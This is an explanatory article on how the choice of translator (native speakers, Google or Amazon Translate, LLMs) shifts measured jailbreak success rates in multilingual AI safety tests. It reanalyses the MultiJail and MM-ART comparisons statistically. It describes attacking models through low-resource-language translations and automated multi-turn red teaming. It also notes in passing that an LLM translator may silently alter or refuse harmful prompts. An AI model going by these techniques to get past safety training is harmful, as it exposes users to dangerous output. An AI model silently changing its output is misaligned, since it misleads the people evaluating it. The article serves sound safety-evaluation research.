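# Human, machine and LLM translation of safety prompts and the unsafe rates they produce

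## How a translator can change a measured unsafe rate

Companies train large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to refuse harmful requests. Safety testers test this training by sending a model a fixed list of such requests and counting how often it complies. Most of these lists were first written in English, and testers usually translate them because writing a new list for every language takes time and money. The count in the new language then depends partly on the translation. A poor or merely unusual translation can make a model look safer or less safe than it is.

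The source prompts are the original English requests, and the target model is the model being tested. The unsafe rate is the share of the target model's responses that a human or machine judge labels unsafe. Many papers call this the attack success rate or jailbreak success rate, where a jailbreak is any prompt that gets a model past its safety training. The translator effect is the difference, in percentage points, between the unsafe rates for two translators' versions of the same source prompts when nothing else changes.

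Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that many published comparisons of attack success rates are between unlike things. A comparison between English and another language usually has this problem, because only the non-English prompts were translated.

### From source prompt to unsafe rate

To test how a model handles a source prompt in Bengali, such as one asking how to steal a car, testers send it a translator's Bengali version. The model usually replies in Bengali, but sometimes in English or a mixture of the two. A judge who reads Bengali can decide from the original reply whether it is safe. Otherwise the testers first translate the reply into English, a step called back-translation. In *All Languages Matter*, Wang, Tu and colleagues (2023) used Google Translate to back-translate the replies to XSafety, their set of safety prompts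 in ten languages, because their judge, ChatGPT, performs better in English.

The judge then picks a label. A refusal is safe, and so is a harmless answer. A reply that gives the help requested is unsafe. A reply that is incoherent, or has nothing to do with the request, is invalid. After the last prompt the testers add up:

unsafe rate = unsafe responses ÷ all responses

*A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) reports a small experiment in which NLLB, Meta's open translation system, translated English test prompts into Hindi, Swahili, Bengali, Yoruba and Tagalog. The target model was Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and Llama Guard, a safety classifier, labeled each response. The 75 prompts that counted toward the result drew no unsafe responses in English and 35 in 375 (9.3%) across the other five languages. Because the experiment used only one translator, we can't tell how much of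 that 9.3% comes from the target model's weaker safety training outside English and how much from NLLB's wording.

Researchers can also use back-translation to check the prompts before the test begins. Marx and Dunaiski (2026), in *Multilingual jailbreaking of LLMs using low-resource languages*, turned their translated prompts back into English and scored how closely the result matched the original. This check takes little effort, but it compares texts separated by two machine translation steps, and a low score may come from an error in the translation back into English.

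Errors by the judge can also change the rate. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026), two ways of scoring the same 150 translated cases gave 96.0% and 2.7%. A fair test of translators therefore keeps the judge and the back-translation fixed and changes only the translator.

### Who translates

Human translators are either professionals or native speakers without professional training. Native speakers produced the translations in MultiJail, the best-known set of translated safety prompts. Native speakers also translated IndicSafe's 500 prompts into 12 South Asian languages, under guidelines that Pattnayak and Chowdhuri (2026) describe as favoring intent over literal wording.

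A machine translation engine is a neural system built only to translate, such as Google Translate, Amazon Translate or NLLB. An LLM translator is a general-purpose language model instructed to translate. *Scaling Multilingual Safety and Reasoning Evaluation through Reasoning-Guided Translation* (Al Sahili, Patras and Purver, 2026) used the LLM GPT-5-mini to translate seven English test sets into 11 languages. An LLM translator has safety training of its own, and may refuse to translate a harmful-looking prompt or alter it without saying so.

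Some projects use different translators for different languages. *CREST* (2025), which presents a safety filter meant to work across many languages, used translation engines for most languages with plenty of training data and GPT-4o or GPT-4.1 for many of the rest. This is a sensible way to get the best available text in each language, but when scores differ between two of those languages, the translator may differ too.

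Some datasets use machine translations corrected by people, and XSafety is the standard example. Wang and colleagues translated the texts with Google Translate and hired professional translators to proofread the result twice. The proofreaders changed 15.5% of the items in the first round and 3.4% in the second, after which a random check of a tenth of the data found more than 99% acceptable. *AfriGuard* (2026), a safety dataset for African languages, also began with Google Translate. Annotators then looked for unnatural phrasing and for any change in whether a prompt was safe or unsafe.

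Later papers describe XSafety's translations differently. *Multilingual Safety Alignment via Self-Distillation* (2026) credits them to "professional translation and proofreading", while Pattnayak and Chowdhuri list the dataset as machine-translated. Both labels are defensible, so it helps to check how a dataset was translated before treating it as evidence for or against either kind of translator. Thirteen of XSafety's 14 categories were originally in Chinese, so most of its English prompts are also translations, and its English unsafe rate is not an untranslated baseline.

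How well any of this works depends on the language. Researchers commonly sort languages by their share of Common Crawl, a public collection of web pages used to train many models. *Multilingual Jailbreak Challenges in Large Language Models* (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), which introduced MultiJail, calls a language high-resource above 1%, medium-resource between 0.1% and 1%, and low-resource below 0.1%. Bengali is low-resource despite having hundreds of millions of speakers, because the categories depend on the amount of text on the web. Shares also vary widely within the low-resource group. Marx and Dunaiski give 0.0095% for both Afrikaans and Kiswahili, 0.0011% for isiZulu and 0.0007% for isiXhosa.

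Scarce text in a language can weaken both the translator and the target model's safety training, which is the main reason their effects are so hard to separate. A language's share of text also doesn't determine how good a translation will be. Afrikaans and Kiswahili have the same share, but Marx and Dunaiski's back-translated prompts scored 0.67 for Afrikaans and 0.52 for Kiswahili on BLEU, a measure of word overlap that runs from 0 to 1.

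### What to do with invalid responses

The formula above counts all responses in the denominator, including invalid ones, as do Deng and colleagues and Wang and colleagues. Other researchers exclude invalid responses, and this choice can reverse a result when a model often produces nonsense. The table illustrates this with Deng and colleagues' figures for Vicuna, an early open model with no specific safety training. Each row covers the same 315 MultiJail prompts.

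| Language | Unsafe | Safe | Invalid | Unsafe rate, all responses | Unsafe rate, invalid dropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 180 | 119 | 16 | 57.1% | 60.2% |
| Bengali | 74 | 6 | 235 | 23.5% | 92.5% |

Vicuna's unsafe rate in Bengali is 23.5% when all 315 responses are counted, less than half its English rate. Excluding invalid responses raises the Bengali rate to 92.5%, far above the English rate. Both figures are correct, but they measure different things. The first is how often a Bengali prompt led to a harmful reply, and it counts gibberish the same as a refusal. The second is based on the 80 valid replies, which may have come from easier prompts that Vicuna managed to understand.

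Studies still differ in how they handle responses that are hard to classify. *Minionese* (Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra, 2026) excludes incoherent responses and counts every other response that is not a refusal as a successful attack. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (Zhang, Patel and colleagues, 2026) treats invalid responses as missing data, which makes little difference there because only 0.7% of responses were invalid or missing. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports a joint test of two models in ten languages by government AI safety institutes, which added a "not applicable" label partway through because of the number of edge cases annotators found.

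How a study counts invalid responses can affect its comparison of translators, because a poor translation tends to produce more of them. If the unsafe rate is calculated over all responses, the extra invalid ones lower it, and the worse translator appears to make the model safer. If invalid responses are excluded, the rate can rise or fall. Readers can calculate both rates if the study reports the shares of unsafe, safe and invalid responses.

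A nonsensical response may come from a mistranslated prompt or from the model's weak command of the language. In *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4*, Yong, Menghini and Bach (2023) translated their prompts with Google Translate, and about two-thirds of GPT-4's responses were unclear in two of their twelve languages. They could not tell which of the two causes was responsible, and they asked for follow-up studies with human translations.

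### How the wording moves the rate

The most obvious way a translator can change the unsafe rate is by losing a prompt's meaning. Zhang and colleagues asked native speakers of Chinese, Thai and Bengali to rate 945 human translations from MultiJail. The raters marked 40 as poor or unintelligible and found notable problems in another 66, together about 11% of the total. In one, "hot-wire a car" had become "warm a car". Explaining how to warm up a car is harmless, so a judge who looks only at the reply will mark it safe. If the translation is unintelligible, the reply will probably be invalid. Both outcomes lower the unsafe rate for reasons unrelated to the model's safety training. Marx and Dunaiski suspect something similar in their isiZulu and isiXhosa results, which had fewer harmful replies but more unrelated and garbled ones.

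Lost meaning does not always lower the unsafe rate. Zhang and colleagues found six severe mistranslations among the prompts whose unsafe verdicts most exceeded what the same models' results on the English originals would predict. One possible explanation is that models don't recognize a garbled request as one to refuse, but their replies still contain enough objectionable content for a judge to mark them unsafe.

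Softened wording is harder to spot, because the translation may be accurate. Zhang and colleagues had native speakers review 30 translations that had perfect quality scores but unusual safety results. In five of them, the request sounded less threatening, less specific, or more formal or casual than in English. Because the sample was small and chosen for its odd results, it can't be used to estimate how common such shifts are. Softening could raise or lower the unsafe rate. A model may answer a milder request when it would have refused the blunt one, which raises the rate. But the answer may also be milder, and the judge may then mark it safe, which lowers the rate. Al Sahili and colleagues therefore require a translated safety prompt to be neither softer nor harsher than its source, though this is hard to check in 11 languages.

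A translation can also keep the meaning but read strangely. Models learn to refuse from examples, and a request phrased in a way no native speaker would use may not resemble any of them. Ifebi and colleagues offer some support for this. In languages with a moderate amount of training data, they found that text with traces of repeated machine translation drew more unsafe answers than ordinary machine translation did. This evidence is limited because repeated translation changes meaning as well as style, and their scoring counts a harmless answer to a garbled request as a success for the attacker.

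These possibilities can raise or lower the measured unsafe rate, so we can't assume which way a translator has biased it. *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* treats its 9.3% figure as a lower bound because the prompts were machine-translated. That holds if NLLB's errors mostly made requests harmless or unintelligible. If its odd phrasing also led models to answer requests they would otherwise have refused, the true figure could be lower.

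Finally, a translator can change which prompts are counted. In two of the seven test sets that Al Sahili and colleagues translated, 978 of 6,820 items failed the first round of checks, for reasons that ranged from refusals to broken formatting. Repairs reduced the failures to four. Silently dropping all 978 would have removed a seventh of the items in those two sets, and if harsher prompts fail more often, the remaining prompts would have been milder than the original list. Al Sahili and colleagues count coverage against every item they meant to translate, so that such gaps stay visible. They also found that 1.2% of the items they audited had passed the format checks but were still in English, so the model's behavior in English would be counted as its behavior in another language.

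Strict quality control removes prompts. Marx and Dunaiski kept only translations that scored well on three back-translation measures, which left 47 prompts from MultiJail and 55 conversations from a set of 537. The translations they kept are better, but the requests may also be simpler.

### Comparing translations prompt by prompt

Suppose a tester has a human and a machine translation of each of 100 source prompts and sends both versions to the same target model. The numbers here are invented.

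| | Machine version unsafe | Machine version not unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Human version unsafe | 6 | 4 |
| Human version not unsafe | 5 | 85 |

The unsafe rate is 10% for the human translations and 11% for the machine translations, but the verdict changed on nine prompts. Six prompts were unsafe in both versions, four only in the human translation, and five only in the machine translation. Testing only the machine translations would therefore have missed four of the ten prompts that were unsafe in the human translation. A paper that reported only the two rates would show a translator effect of one percentage point, and most readers would conclude that the translator hardly matters.

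Those nine are discordant pairs, meaning source prompts whose two translations get different verdicts from the same target model. Four differ in one direction and five in the other, so they nearly cancel in the totals.

*Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) includes a case in which two language models disagreed on 241 items of a commonsense test, yet their total scores differed by only one item. In the same way, two translators' versions of a prompt set can produce different results on many prompts but nearly the same unsafe rate.

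The discordant pairs also provide all the statistical evidence about which translation has the higher rate. The usual tool is McNemar's test, which *Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis* (2026) explains with a worked example from software. The test excludes every item on which the two methods agree and checks whether the rest split more unevenly than coin flips would. A split of four to five is as even as nine pairs can be, so the test gives no evidence of a difference. If all nine had been unsafe only in the machine version, the rates would have been 6% and 15%, and coin flips would produce a split that uneven about four times in a thousand. *Scam2Prompt* (2025) applies the same test to safety verdicts, with two models in place of two translators.

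An even split is evidence only about the totals. Somebody has to read the nine pairs to find out whether the translations affected individual prompts. A bilingual reader might find that the machine version garbled three requests and the human version softened two.

Some discordant pairs will be unrelated to translation, because a model can answer the same prompt differently each time. Pattnayak and Chowdhuri found that answers to an IndicSafe prompt received the same label in all 12 languages only 12.8% of the time. That rate is low partly because the standard was strict. There were four labels, and a refusal in one language counted as a disagreement with a safe answer in another. Chance variation between runs may also have lowered it. Zhang and colleagues sent each prompt ten times to account for such variation, after a simulation in which single runs hid most of the underlying pattern.

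Running one of the translations twice shows how many verdicts change even when the translation stays the same. If eight verdicts change between two runs of the human translation, nine changes between the human and machine versions are little evidence of a translator effect. If only one changes, the translator probably caused most of the nine.

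## Native speakers against Google Translate in the MultiJail study

The 2023 study that introduced MultiJail appears to be the first to directly measure how the choice of translator affects unsafe rates. Deng and colleagues sent the same harmful prompts in nine languages to GPT-3.5-turbo, a model then behind ChatGPT. They tested two translations of each prompt, one by native speakers and one by Google Translate. The unsafe rate was 10.19% with the human translations and 11.15% with the machine translations.

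The comparison is worth examining closely, even though it takes up only one paragraph and one chart in a paper mostly about other things and tests a model from June 2023. Researchers still use the prompts, and any comparison of translators faces the same statistical problems.

### How the prompts were made

In a pilot, Deng and colleagues used Google Translate to translate 15 harmful prompts from OpenAI's GPT-4 report into 30 languages. GPT-3.5-turbo's average unsafe rate was about 11% in the ten high-resource languages and 55% in the ten low-resource ones.

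MultiJail's 315 source prompts are those 15 prompts and 300 more from a collection of test conversations published by the AI company Anthropic. The researchers used the collection's harmlessness scores and topic tags to choose harmful conversations, left out general questions and answers, and kept only the opening sentence of each conversation. Native speakers translated all 315 prompts into three high-resource languages (Chinese, Italian and Vietnamese), three medium-resource languages (Arabic, Korean and Thai) and three low-resource languages (Bengali, Swahili and Javanese).

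The translators had instructions to preserve the original meaning. A separate group of native speakers checked a random sample of their work, and the researchers aimed for a pass rate above 97%. They don't report the sample's size or its actual pass rate. Even at exactly 97%, about 85 of the 2,835 translations would be faulty, and Zhang and colleagues' raters did find bad items. The researchers also don't describe any check of Google's translations. The study therefore compares two imperfect sets of translations, and the human set isn't a standard of correctness.

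Google's translations drew unsafe responses 55% of the time in low-resource languages in the pilot, while the native speakers' translations in MultiJail did so 14.92% of the time. This 40-point gap does not measure the effect of the translator, because the pilot used only 15 prompts, chosen for their potential to get past safety training, and covered ten low-resource languages instead of three. Only the direct comparison of human and Google translations holds the prompts and languages constant.

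### The comparison

To compare human and machine translation directly, Deng and colleagues replaced the human translations with Google's and kept the rest of the procedure the same. They sent each prompt without the jailbreak instruction they used in another part of the study. They set the temperature, which controls how random a model's word choices are, to 0. Google Translate translated the responses into English, and GPT-4 labeled each one safe, unsafe or invalid. The researchers had chosen GPT-4 as the judge after its labels in the pilot largely agreed with those of human raters.

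Both sets of responses went through the same back-translation and judge, so mistakes in those steps would create a gap in unsafe rates between the human and machine translations only if they affected one set more than the other.

The 10.19% unsafe rate for human translations is GPT-3.5-turbo's average from the main results. GPT-4, the other model in those results, averaged 5.96% on the same translations, but the researchers give no machine-translation figure for it, so the comparison covers only one target model.

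The table gives GPT-3.5-turbo's results with the human translations. The counts follow from the published percentages.

| Language | Resource level | Unsafe responses out of 315 | Unsafe rate | Invalid rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | High | 7 | 2.2% | 0.0% |
| Italian | High | 9 | 2.9% | 0.3% |
| Vietnamese | High | 25 | 7.9% | 1.3% |
| Arabic | Medium | 19 | 6.0% | 0.3% |
| Korean | Medium | 31 | 9.8% | 1.6% |
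| Thai | Medium | 57 | 18.1% | 2.5% |
| Bengali | Low | 89 | 28.3% | 8.3% |
| Swahili | Low | 25 | 7.9% | 0.3% |
| Javanese | Low | 27 | 8.6% | 11.4% |
| All nine | | 289 of 2,835 | 10.2% | 2.9% |

An unsafe rate of 11.15% over the same 2,835 prompts is 316 unsafe responses, 27 more than with the human translations. That is an average of three more per language, but the average doesn't show how evenly they were spread. Deng and colleagues show the machine-translation rates for individual languages in a chart but don't list the numbers.

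Thai and Bengali account for 146 of the 289 unsafe responses in the table, just over half. The overall result therefore depends heavily on how Google Translate translated the prompts into those two languages. If all 27 extra unsafe responses had been in Bengali, the Bengali unsafe rate would have risen from 28.3% to 36.8%. The same total could come from larger increases in some languages, partly offset by decreases in others.

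The MultiJail study also doesn't report an invalid-response rate for the machine-translated prompts. This matters most for Bengali and Javanese, where many responses were invalid even with human translations. Any extra invalid responses in those languages would have lowered the unsafe rate for machine translation.

### Could the gap be chance?

A simple check treats the two sets of responses as independent samples, as if the researchers had given each translator a different list of prompts. The standard error, which measures how much a difference would typically vary by chance, is then:

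standard error = √[p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n]

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two unsafe rates and n is 2,835. The standard error is 0.82 percentage points. The observed gap of 0.95 points (calculated from the counts) is about 1.2 standard errors. If the translator made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least that large about one time in four.

However, the samples are not independent, because both contain the same source prompts. A request that the model refuses in one Korean version will often get a refusal in the other. McNemar's test takes this into account by using only the discordant pairs. Call the number of pairs that were unsafe only in the machine version b, and the number unsafe only in the human version c. If the pairs split like coin flips, each one adds either +1 or −1 to the difference b − c, and the standard error of the total is the square root of the number of discordant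 pairs. The test statistic is:

z = (b − c) / √(b + c)

A value of z above 1.96 or below −1.96 is significant at the 5% level. In MultiJail, b − c is the difference between the two unsafe totals, 27, because pairs that were unsafe in both versions add equally to each total. The missing number is b + c, which Deng and colleagues do not appear to give. It could be as low as 27, if every discordant pair was unsafe only in the machine version, or as high as 605, if no pair was unsafe in both.

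The next table shows how much the answer depends on it. The p-value is the probability of a split at least this uneven if neither translator's prompts tend to lead to more unsafe responses than the other's.

| Discordant pairs | Unsafe only in machine version | Unsafe only in human version | Unsafe in both | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 101 | 64 | 37 | 252 | 0.007 |
| 171 | 99 | 72 | 217 | 0.04 |
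| 251 | 139 | 112 | 177 | 0.09 |
| 401 | 214 | 187 | 102 | 0.18 |
| 541 | 284 | 257 | 32 | 0.25 |

All five rows have the same unsafe rates, 10.19% for the human translations and 11.15% for Google's. The gap is statistically significant only if fewer than about 190 prompts were unsafe in just one of the two versions. That requires at least 208 of the 289 prompts that were unsafe in the human version, or 72%, to have been unsafe in Google's too.

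The last row gives nearly the same result as the independent-samples check because, with 541 discordant pairs, the two versions would share only 32 unsafe verdicts, about as many as if their verdicts were independent. Such low overlap is unlikely for two translations of the same request, so the independent-samples check probably understates the evidence for a translator effect. Calculating by how much would require the paired verdicts.

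The cutoff of 190 also depends slightly on which version of McNemar's test one uses. *The aggregation paradox for statistical rankings and nonparametric tests* gives a version with a continuity correction, which subtracts one from the difference before dividing and lowers the cutoff to about 176. It calls for exact probabilities instead of an approximation when there are fewer than about 20 discordant pairs. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013) compared several versions in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data* and preferred the plain approximation and a "mid-p" test, which counts only half the probability of the exact split observed, over the standard exact test. *TRIAGE*, a 2026 review of methods for evaluating medical AI, describes the mid-p version as a common choice for small and moderate samples. With well over a hundred discordant pairs, the choice of version would matter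 only near the cutoff.

### How many pairs a study needs

A researcher planning a new comparison can estimate in advance how many pairs it will take. Let δ be the true translator effect and d the share of pairs that are discordant, both written as fractions. With n pairs, the expected value of b − c is nδ, and its standard error is about √(nd). To have an 80% chance of a significant result, the expected difference should be about 2.8 standard errors: 1.96 to reach significance, plus 0.84 to reach it four times out of five. Solving for n gives:

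n ≈ 7.85 d / δ²

The 7.85 is the square of the unrounded value of 2.8. If the true effect equals the 0.95 percentage points seen in MultiJail and 6% of pairs are discordant, the formula gives about 5,200 pairs. The 6% is an assumption, so the table includes other values.

| Discordant share | Pairs needed for a 0.95-point effect | For a 2-point effect | For a 5-point effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6% | 5,200 | 1,180 | 190 |
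| 12% | 10,400 | 2,360 | 380 |
| 20% | 17,300 | 3,930 | 630 |

Doubling the discordant share doubles the number of pairs required, while halving the effect quadruples it. MultiJail's 2,835 pairs are enough to detect a two-point effect at a discordant share of 6% or 12%, but not a one-point effect.

A researcher who wants a dependable answer needs the larger sample, even though the observed gap in the earlier table was significant with 171 discordant pairs, or 6% of the total. If the true effect were 0.95 points and 6% of pairs were discordant, about half of all studies of MultiJail's size would, by chance, fail to reach significance.

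The study has much less power to detect an effect in a single language. With 315 pairs and a discordant share of 6%, it has an 80% chance of detecting an effect of about 3.9 points. The discordant share could easily be higher in a language like Bengali, where more than a quarter of the responses were unsafe. At 20%, the smallest effect the study could reliably detect would be about 7 points. A chart of nine languages will therefore show some differences of a few points, in either direction, that are only noise.

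### Why nine translations are not nine independent items

All of these calculations treat the 2,835 pairs as independent, but they come from only 315 source prompts. Suppose a source prompt contains a slang word that Google Translate translates literally. It may well make that mistake in several languages, and if the literal meaning sounds harmless, the machine version may produce safe responses in all of them. The test would then count several discordant pairs that all came from the same slang word.

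In the extreme case, where all nine translations of a prompt always change together, the study would have 315 independent items, and the gap of 27 responses would amount to three source prompts.

Some evidence suggests that unsafe responses cluster by prompt. Deng and colleagues report that 44.76% of the source prompts, or 141 of 315, drew an unsafe response from GPT-3.5-turbo in at least one language. If unsafe responses were independent across languages, we would expect about 63%, or 200 prompts, based on the rates in the first table. The prompts that drew any unsafe responses drew about two each on average.

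That doesn't settle how much clustering affects the comparison of translators. Some requests are more likely to draw an unsafe answer whoever translates them, but comparing two versions of the same prompt largely removes this effect. The published figures don't show whether switching translators tends to change the verdict on a request in the same direction across languages, which is what matters for the test.

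A standard approximation for clustering of that kind multiplies the variance by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of languages and ρ is the correlation between the changes in any two languages for the same prompt. With nine languages, even a weak correlation of 0.1 makes the variance 1.8 times as large. The gap of 27 would then be significant only with fewer than about 105 discordant pairs, instead of 190, and the planned sample would have to grow from 5,200 pairs to more than 9,000.

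The remedy is to analyze the results by source prompt. For each prompt, a researcher can count the languages in which the machine translation drew an unsafe response and subtract the number in which the human translation did. This gives 315 scores between −9 and 9, which in MultiJail add up to 27. An ordinary test of whether their average differs from zero allows for any clustering, because it treats each source prompt as a single item. The average is 0.086, which would be significant if the standard deviation of the scores were below about 0.78. The calculation needs only the verdicts the researchers already had.

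Clustering also affects how best to expand a study. Adding a tenth language to MultiJail would provide 315 more pairs, but all of them would come from the same English prompts. Translating 35 new English prompts into the existing nine languages would provide as many pairs and would usually be more informative. It would also make the results less dependent on the particular requests in the original list.

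### Enough to elicit unsafe content, but interchangeable?

Deng and colleagues conclude that machine translation is enough to get unsafe content from the model, without a native speaker. Their data support this, since GPT-3.5-turbo gave 316 unsafe responses to Google's translations. The statistical problems above hardly affect the conclusion, which would hold whether the unsafe rate for human translations had been 5% or 20%.

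The comparison also supports the study's broader finding that GPT-3.5-turbo was less safe outside English. The model gave unsafe responses to two of the 315 English prompts (0.63%). Its average unsafe rate in the other languages was about ten percentage points higher with either translator, and the two translators' averages differed by only about one point. The native speakers' wording alone is therefore unlikely to explain the result, though errors common to both translators could still have contributed.

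Testers who want to save money by replacing native speakers with Google Translate need the stronger claim that the two give the same measurement. A nonsignificant difference would not establish this, since a study can easily be too small to detect a real effect. The testers would have to decide beforehand how large a difference they could accept, then show that all plausible values of the difference fall within that limit.

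Suppose these testers would accept a difference of two points in either direction. If MultiJail had 171 discordant pairs, the 95% confidence interval for the translator effect would run from about 0.05 to 1.9 points. The two translators would be close enough for the testers, even though the difference was statistically significant. With 541 discordant pairs, the interval would run from about −0.7 to 2.6 points, and the testers could not rule out an effect larger than their limit. Clustering by source prompt could widen both intervals.

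A limit that is reasonable for the average may also be too generous for a particular language. A two-point change is modest for Bengali, where the unsafe rate is 28.3%, but it would nearly double the 2.2% rate for Chinese. Someone using the test to decide which languages most need additional safety training would want both sets of translations to give similar rates in each language. Finding the individual requests that a model handles badly would require similar results on each prompt, and two average rates provide almost no evidence about that.

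The result applies to one model and one translation engine as they were in 2023. Researchers have since reused MultiJail's human translations to test newer models against a different engine.

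## Native speakers against Amazon Translate on newer models

In *Multi-lingual Multi-turn Automated Red Teaming for LLMs*, Singhania, Dupuy and colleagues (2025) cited the MultiJail comparison to justify leaving human translators out of safety testing. They were designing MM-ART, an automated system built at Amazon that tests chatbots over several turns of conversation in many languages. They then ran their own comparison, using four newer models and Amazon Translate instead of Google's engine. Unsafe rates for the human and machine translations differed by less than five percentage points in each of four languages, which the researchers took as confirmation that their approach works.

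### One translation out of ten

MM-ART begins with an English prompt. Amazon Translate puts it into the test language, the target model replies in that language, and Amazon Translate turns the reply into English. The language model Mixtral-8x7B then reads the English conversation and writes the next prompt, which Amazon Translate also puts into the test language. A five-turn conversation therefore involves ten translations, five of prompts and five of replies. The judge, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, labels the English version of each reply safe or unsafe.

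For the comparison, the researchers replaced only the first of those ten translations with the native speakers' versions from MultiJail. They kept the 178 MultiJail prompts that fit their seven harm categories and left out the other 137. Prompts about discrimination (51) and about weapons and drugs (41) make up just over half of the set. The rest concern misinformation (29), sexual content (26), animal abuse (13), private information (10) and self-injury (8).

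Singhania and colleagues tested six target models but left the two smallest, Llama 3.2 1B and 3B, out of their detailed analysis because both did poorly on safety. The remaining four are Llama 3.1 8B and 70B, Mistral Large 2 and Command R+, all released in 2024. We therefore can't tell from this comparison whether awkward wording affects small models more strongly.

The comparison uses only the first reply in each conversation. From the second turn on, Amazon Translate translates the prompts in both versions, so a rate measured after five turns in the human-translated version would mix one human translation with four machine ones. Mixtral also writes each new prompt in response to the last reply, so the two versions may contain different requests by the third turn.

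The restriction makes the test cleaner, but the first turn also affects later ones. By the fifth turn, 54.7% of all MM-ART's conversations had produced something unsafe. The figure was 6.6% when the model refused the first prompt, which implies about 74% when it didn't. Some of that difference arises because models refuse the most blatant requests. Still, a translation that turns a refusal into an answer could also affect later turns, and a first-turn comparison would miss that effect.

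### Higher in most cases, lower in Bengali

Singhania and colleagues found no significant effect of the translator in Italian, Arabic and Thai, though they report no statistical test. Amazon's translations drew slightly more unsafe replies than native speakers' translations in most cases, but fewer in Bengali, the one low-resource language. The gap was most visible in Bengali, though it stayed within five points in all four languages.

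Machine-translated prompts had a slightly higher unsafe rate than human-translated ones, a difference in the same direction as the MultiJail result. But the two studies share source prompts and human translations, so a quirk in the prompts or translations would affect both results.

One such quirk may come from MultiJail's publication. Singhania and colleagues suggest that developers could have tuned recent models on its prompts or similar ones, which would help explain why the set draws so many refusals. If any developer trained on the published translations, the models would have seen the native speakers' exact wording but not Amazon's. They would then refuse the human version more readily, and machine translation would look slightly more effective for a reason unrelated to its quality. Nobody has shown that this happened with these four models.

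The researchers suggest that machine translation sometimes misses subtleties of Bengali, which could plausibly explain the gap. But the gap might also be due to chance or to errors in the human translations. Zhang and colleagues' raters found errors in MultiJail, and a mistranslation can raise the unsafe rate as well as lower it.

Singhania and colleagues used a second judge to detect refusals, so they already had the data to compare refusal rates for the two Bengali versions. If Amazon's version drew fewer unsafe replies but no more refusals, the models were probably giving harmless or confused answers to requests that had lost their meaning. More refusals would suggest that the machine translation kept enough of the meaning to trigger them.

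To confirm the explanation, bilingual readers would need to read the Bengali discordant pairs without knowing the verdicts and mark which version, if either, had changed the request. The researchers could then correct the faulty translations and run them again. If lost subtleties caused the gap, correcting Amazon's versions should close most of it. Repeating the comparison in Swahili and Javanese, for which MultiJail also has human translations, would show whether the pattern extends to other low-resource languages.

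### How large is five points?

For each language, four models answered 178 prompts in both translations, giving 712 pairs of replies. A five-point gap means about 36 more unsafe replies with one translator than with the other, or about nine per model.

The sampling error depends on the unsafe rate. In MM-ART's main results, Arabic MultiJail prompts drew an unsafe first reply 25.5% of the time, averaged over all six models. If we round this to 25% and treat the two sets of replies as independent, the standard error of the gap between their unsafe rates is 2.3 points. A five-point gap is then 2.2 standard errors, and chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 3% of the time.

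That calculation ignores pairing by prompt, which usually makes the comparison more precise, and clustering, which makes it less precise. Replies are clustered across models because all four receive the same text when Amazon Translate garbles a prompt. The table gives the smallest gap in one language that would be significant at the 5% level, for different values of the discordant share and of the correlation between models in how their verdicts change.

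| Discordant share | Changes unrelated across models | Correlation of 0.3 | Models always change together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.3 points | 3.2 points | 4.6 points |
| 20% | 3.3 points | 4.5 points | 6.6 points |
| 30% | 4.0 points | 5.5 points | 8.0 points |

The last column also applies to any one model taken alone.

Singhania and colleagues don't report the discordant share, but Larsen's *The Instability of Safety* (2025) gives some idea of it. Larsen sent 876 harmful English prompts to four models, including Llama 3.1 8B, and repeated each one five times at several temperatures. For Llama, the label changed at least once in the five runs for 12.7% of prompts at a temperature of 0.3 and for 17.2% at 0.7. MM-ART used a temperature of 0.5, which is between the two. Those figures imply that any two runs would disagree on roughly 6% to 9% of prompts even with identical wording.

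The discordant share from randomness in MM-ART could be higher or lower than Larsen's. It could be lower because Larsen used three labels, and merging them into safe and unsafe reduced the number of changes. It could be higher because prompts that models answered more often were also less stable, and the models in MM-ART gave unsafe answers more often than Larsen's Llama did. Randomness alone could therefore plausibly produce a discordant share of 10%, and any real translator effect would add to it.

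The middle row is closest to what a rule of thumb predicts. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) compared many pairs of models on the same questions and found that the variance of the difference between two models was usually close to the variance of one model's score. At an unsafe rate of 25%, that gives a discordant share of about 19%. One model's results on two translations should agree more often than two different models' results do, so 19% may be too high.

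On these assumptions, the Bengali gap of nearly five points, the largest of the four, could be a real effect or noise. Even if the translator made no difference in any language, there would be about a 19% chance that at least one of four independent comparisons came out significant. A gap of one or two points in Italian, Arabic or Thai would be within the noise even in the most favorable cell of the table.

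Repeating each prompt would help a good deal. In one of Wang's examples, a coding test with 164 questions, a paired comparison of two typical models needs a difference of about 8 points to reach significance with one answer per question, but only 2 to 4 points when many answers are averaged. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) also recommends repeated answers, and advises against lowering the temperature just to reduce noise because that changes the behavior under study. But the prompt set is narrow, with 178 requests, more than half of them from two categories, so repetition would still leave some uncertainty about other requests.

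To show that the two translators are interchangeable, the researchers would also have needed to set a limit in advance on the gap between them. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes this approach for another kind of comparison. With a limit of five points, a discordant share of 20% and a correlation of 0.3, a language with an observed gap of zero would have a 95% confidence interval of about ±4.5 points and would narrowly pass. An observed gap of 4.9 points would have an interval from about 0.4 to 9.4 and would fail.

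### Do errors in translating the replies cancel out?

The replies are translated into English for the judge, so a translation error can change the verdict. Singhania and colleagues acknowledge this but expect the errors to shift both unsafe rates by the same amount, since the two versions differ only in their prompts.

If the judge's error rates were the same for both translators, they would still shrink any real gap between the translators' unsafe rates, though they would not create one. Suppose that for both translators the judge misses 20% of unsafe replies because of back-translation and wrongly flags 5% of safe ones. True unsafe rates of 30% and 24% would then appear as 27.5% and 23%, reducing the gap from 6 points to 4.5.

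The error rates may also differ, because different prompts lead to different replies. A garbled Bengali prompt may produce a rambling or partly English reply, which Amazon Translate may translate less accurately than a fluent one.

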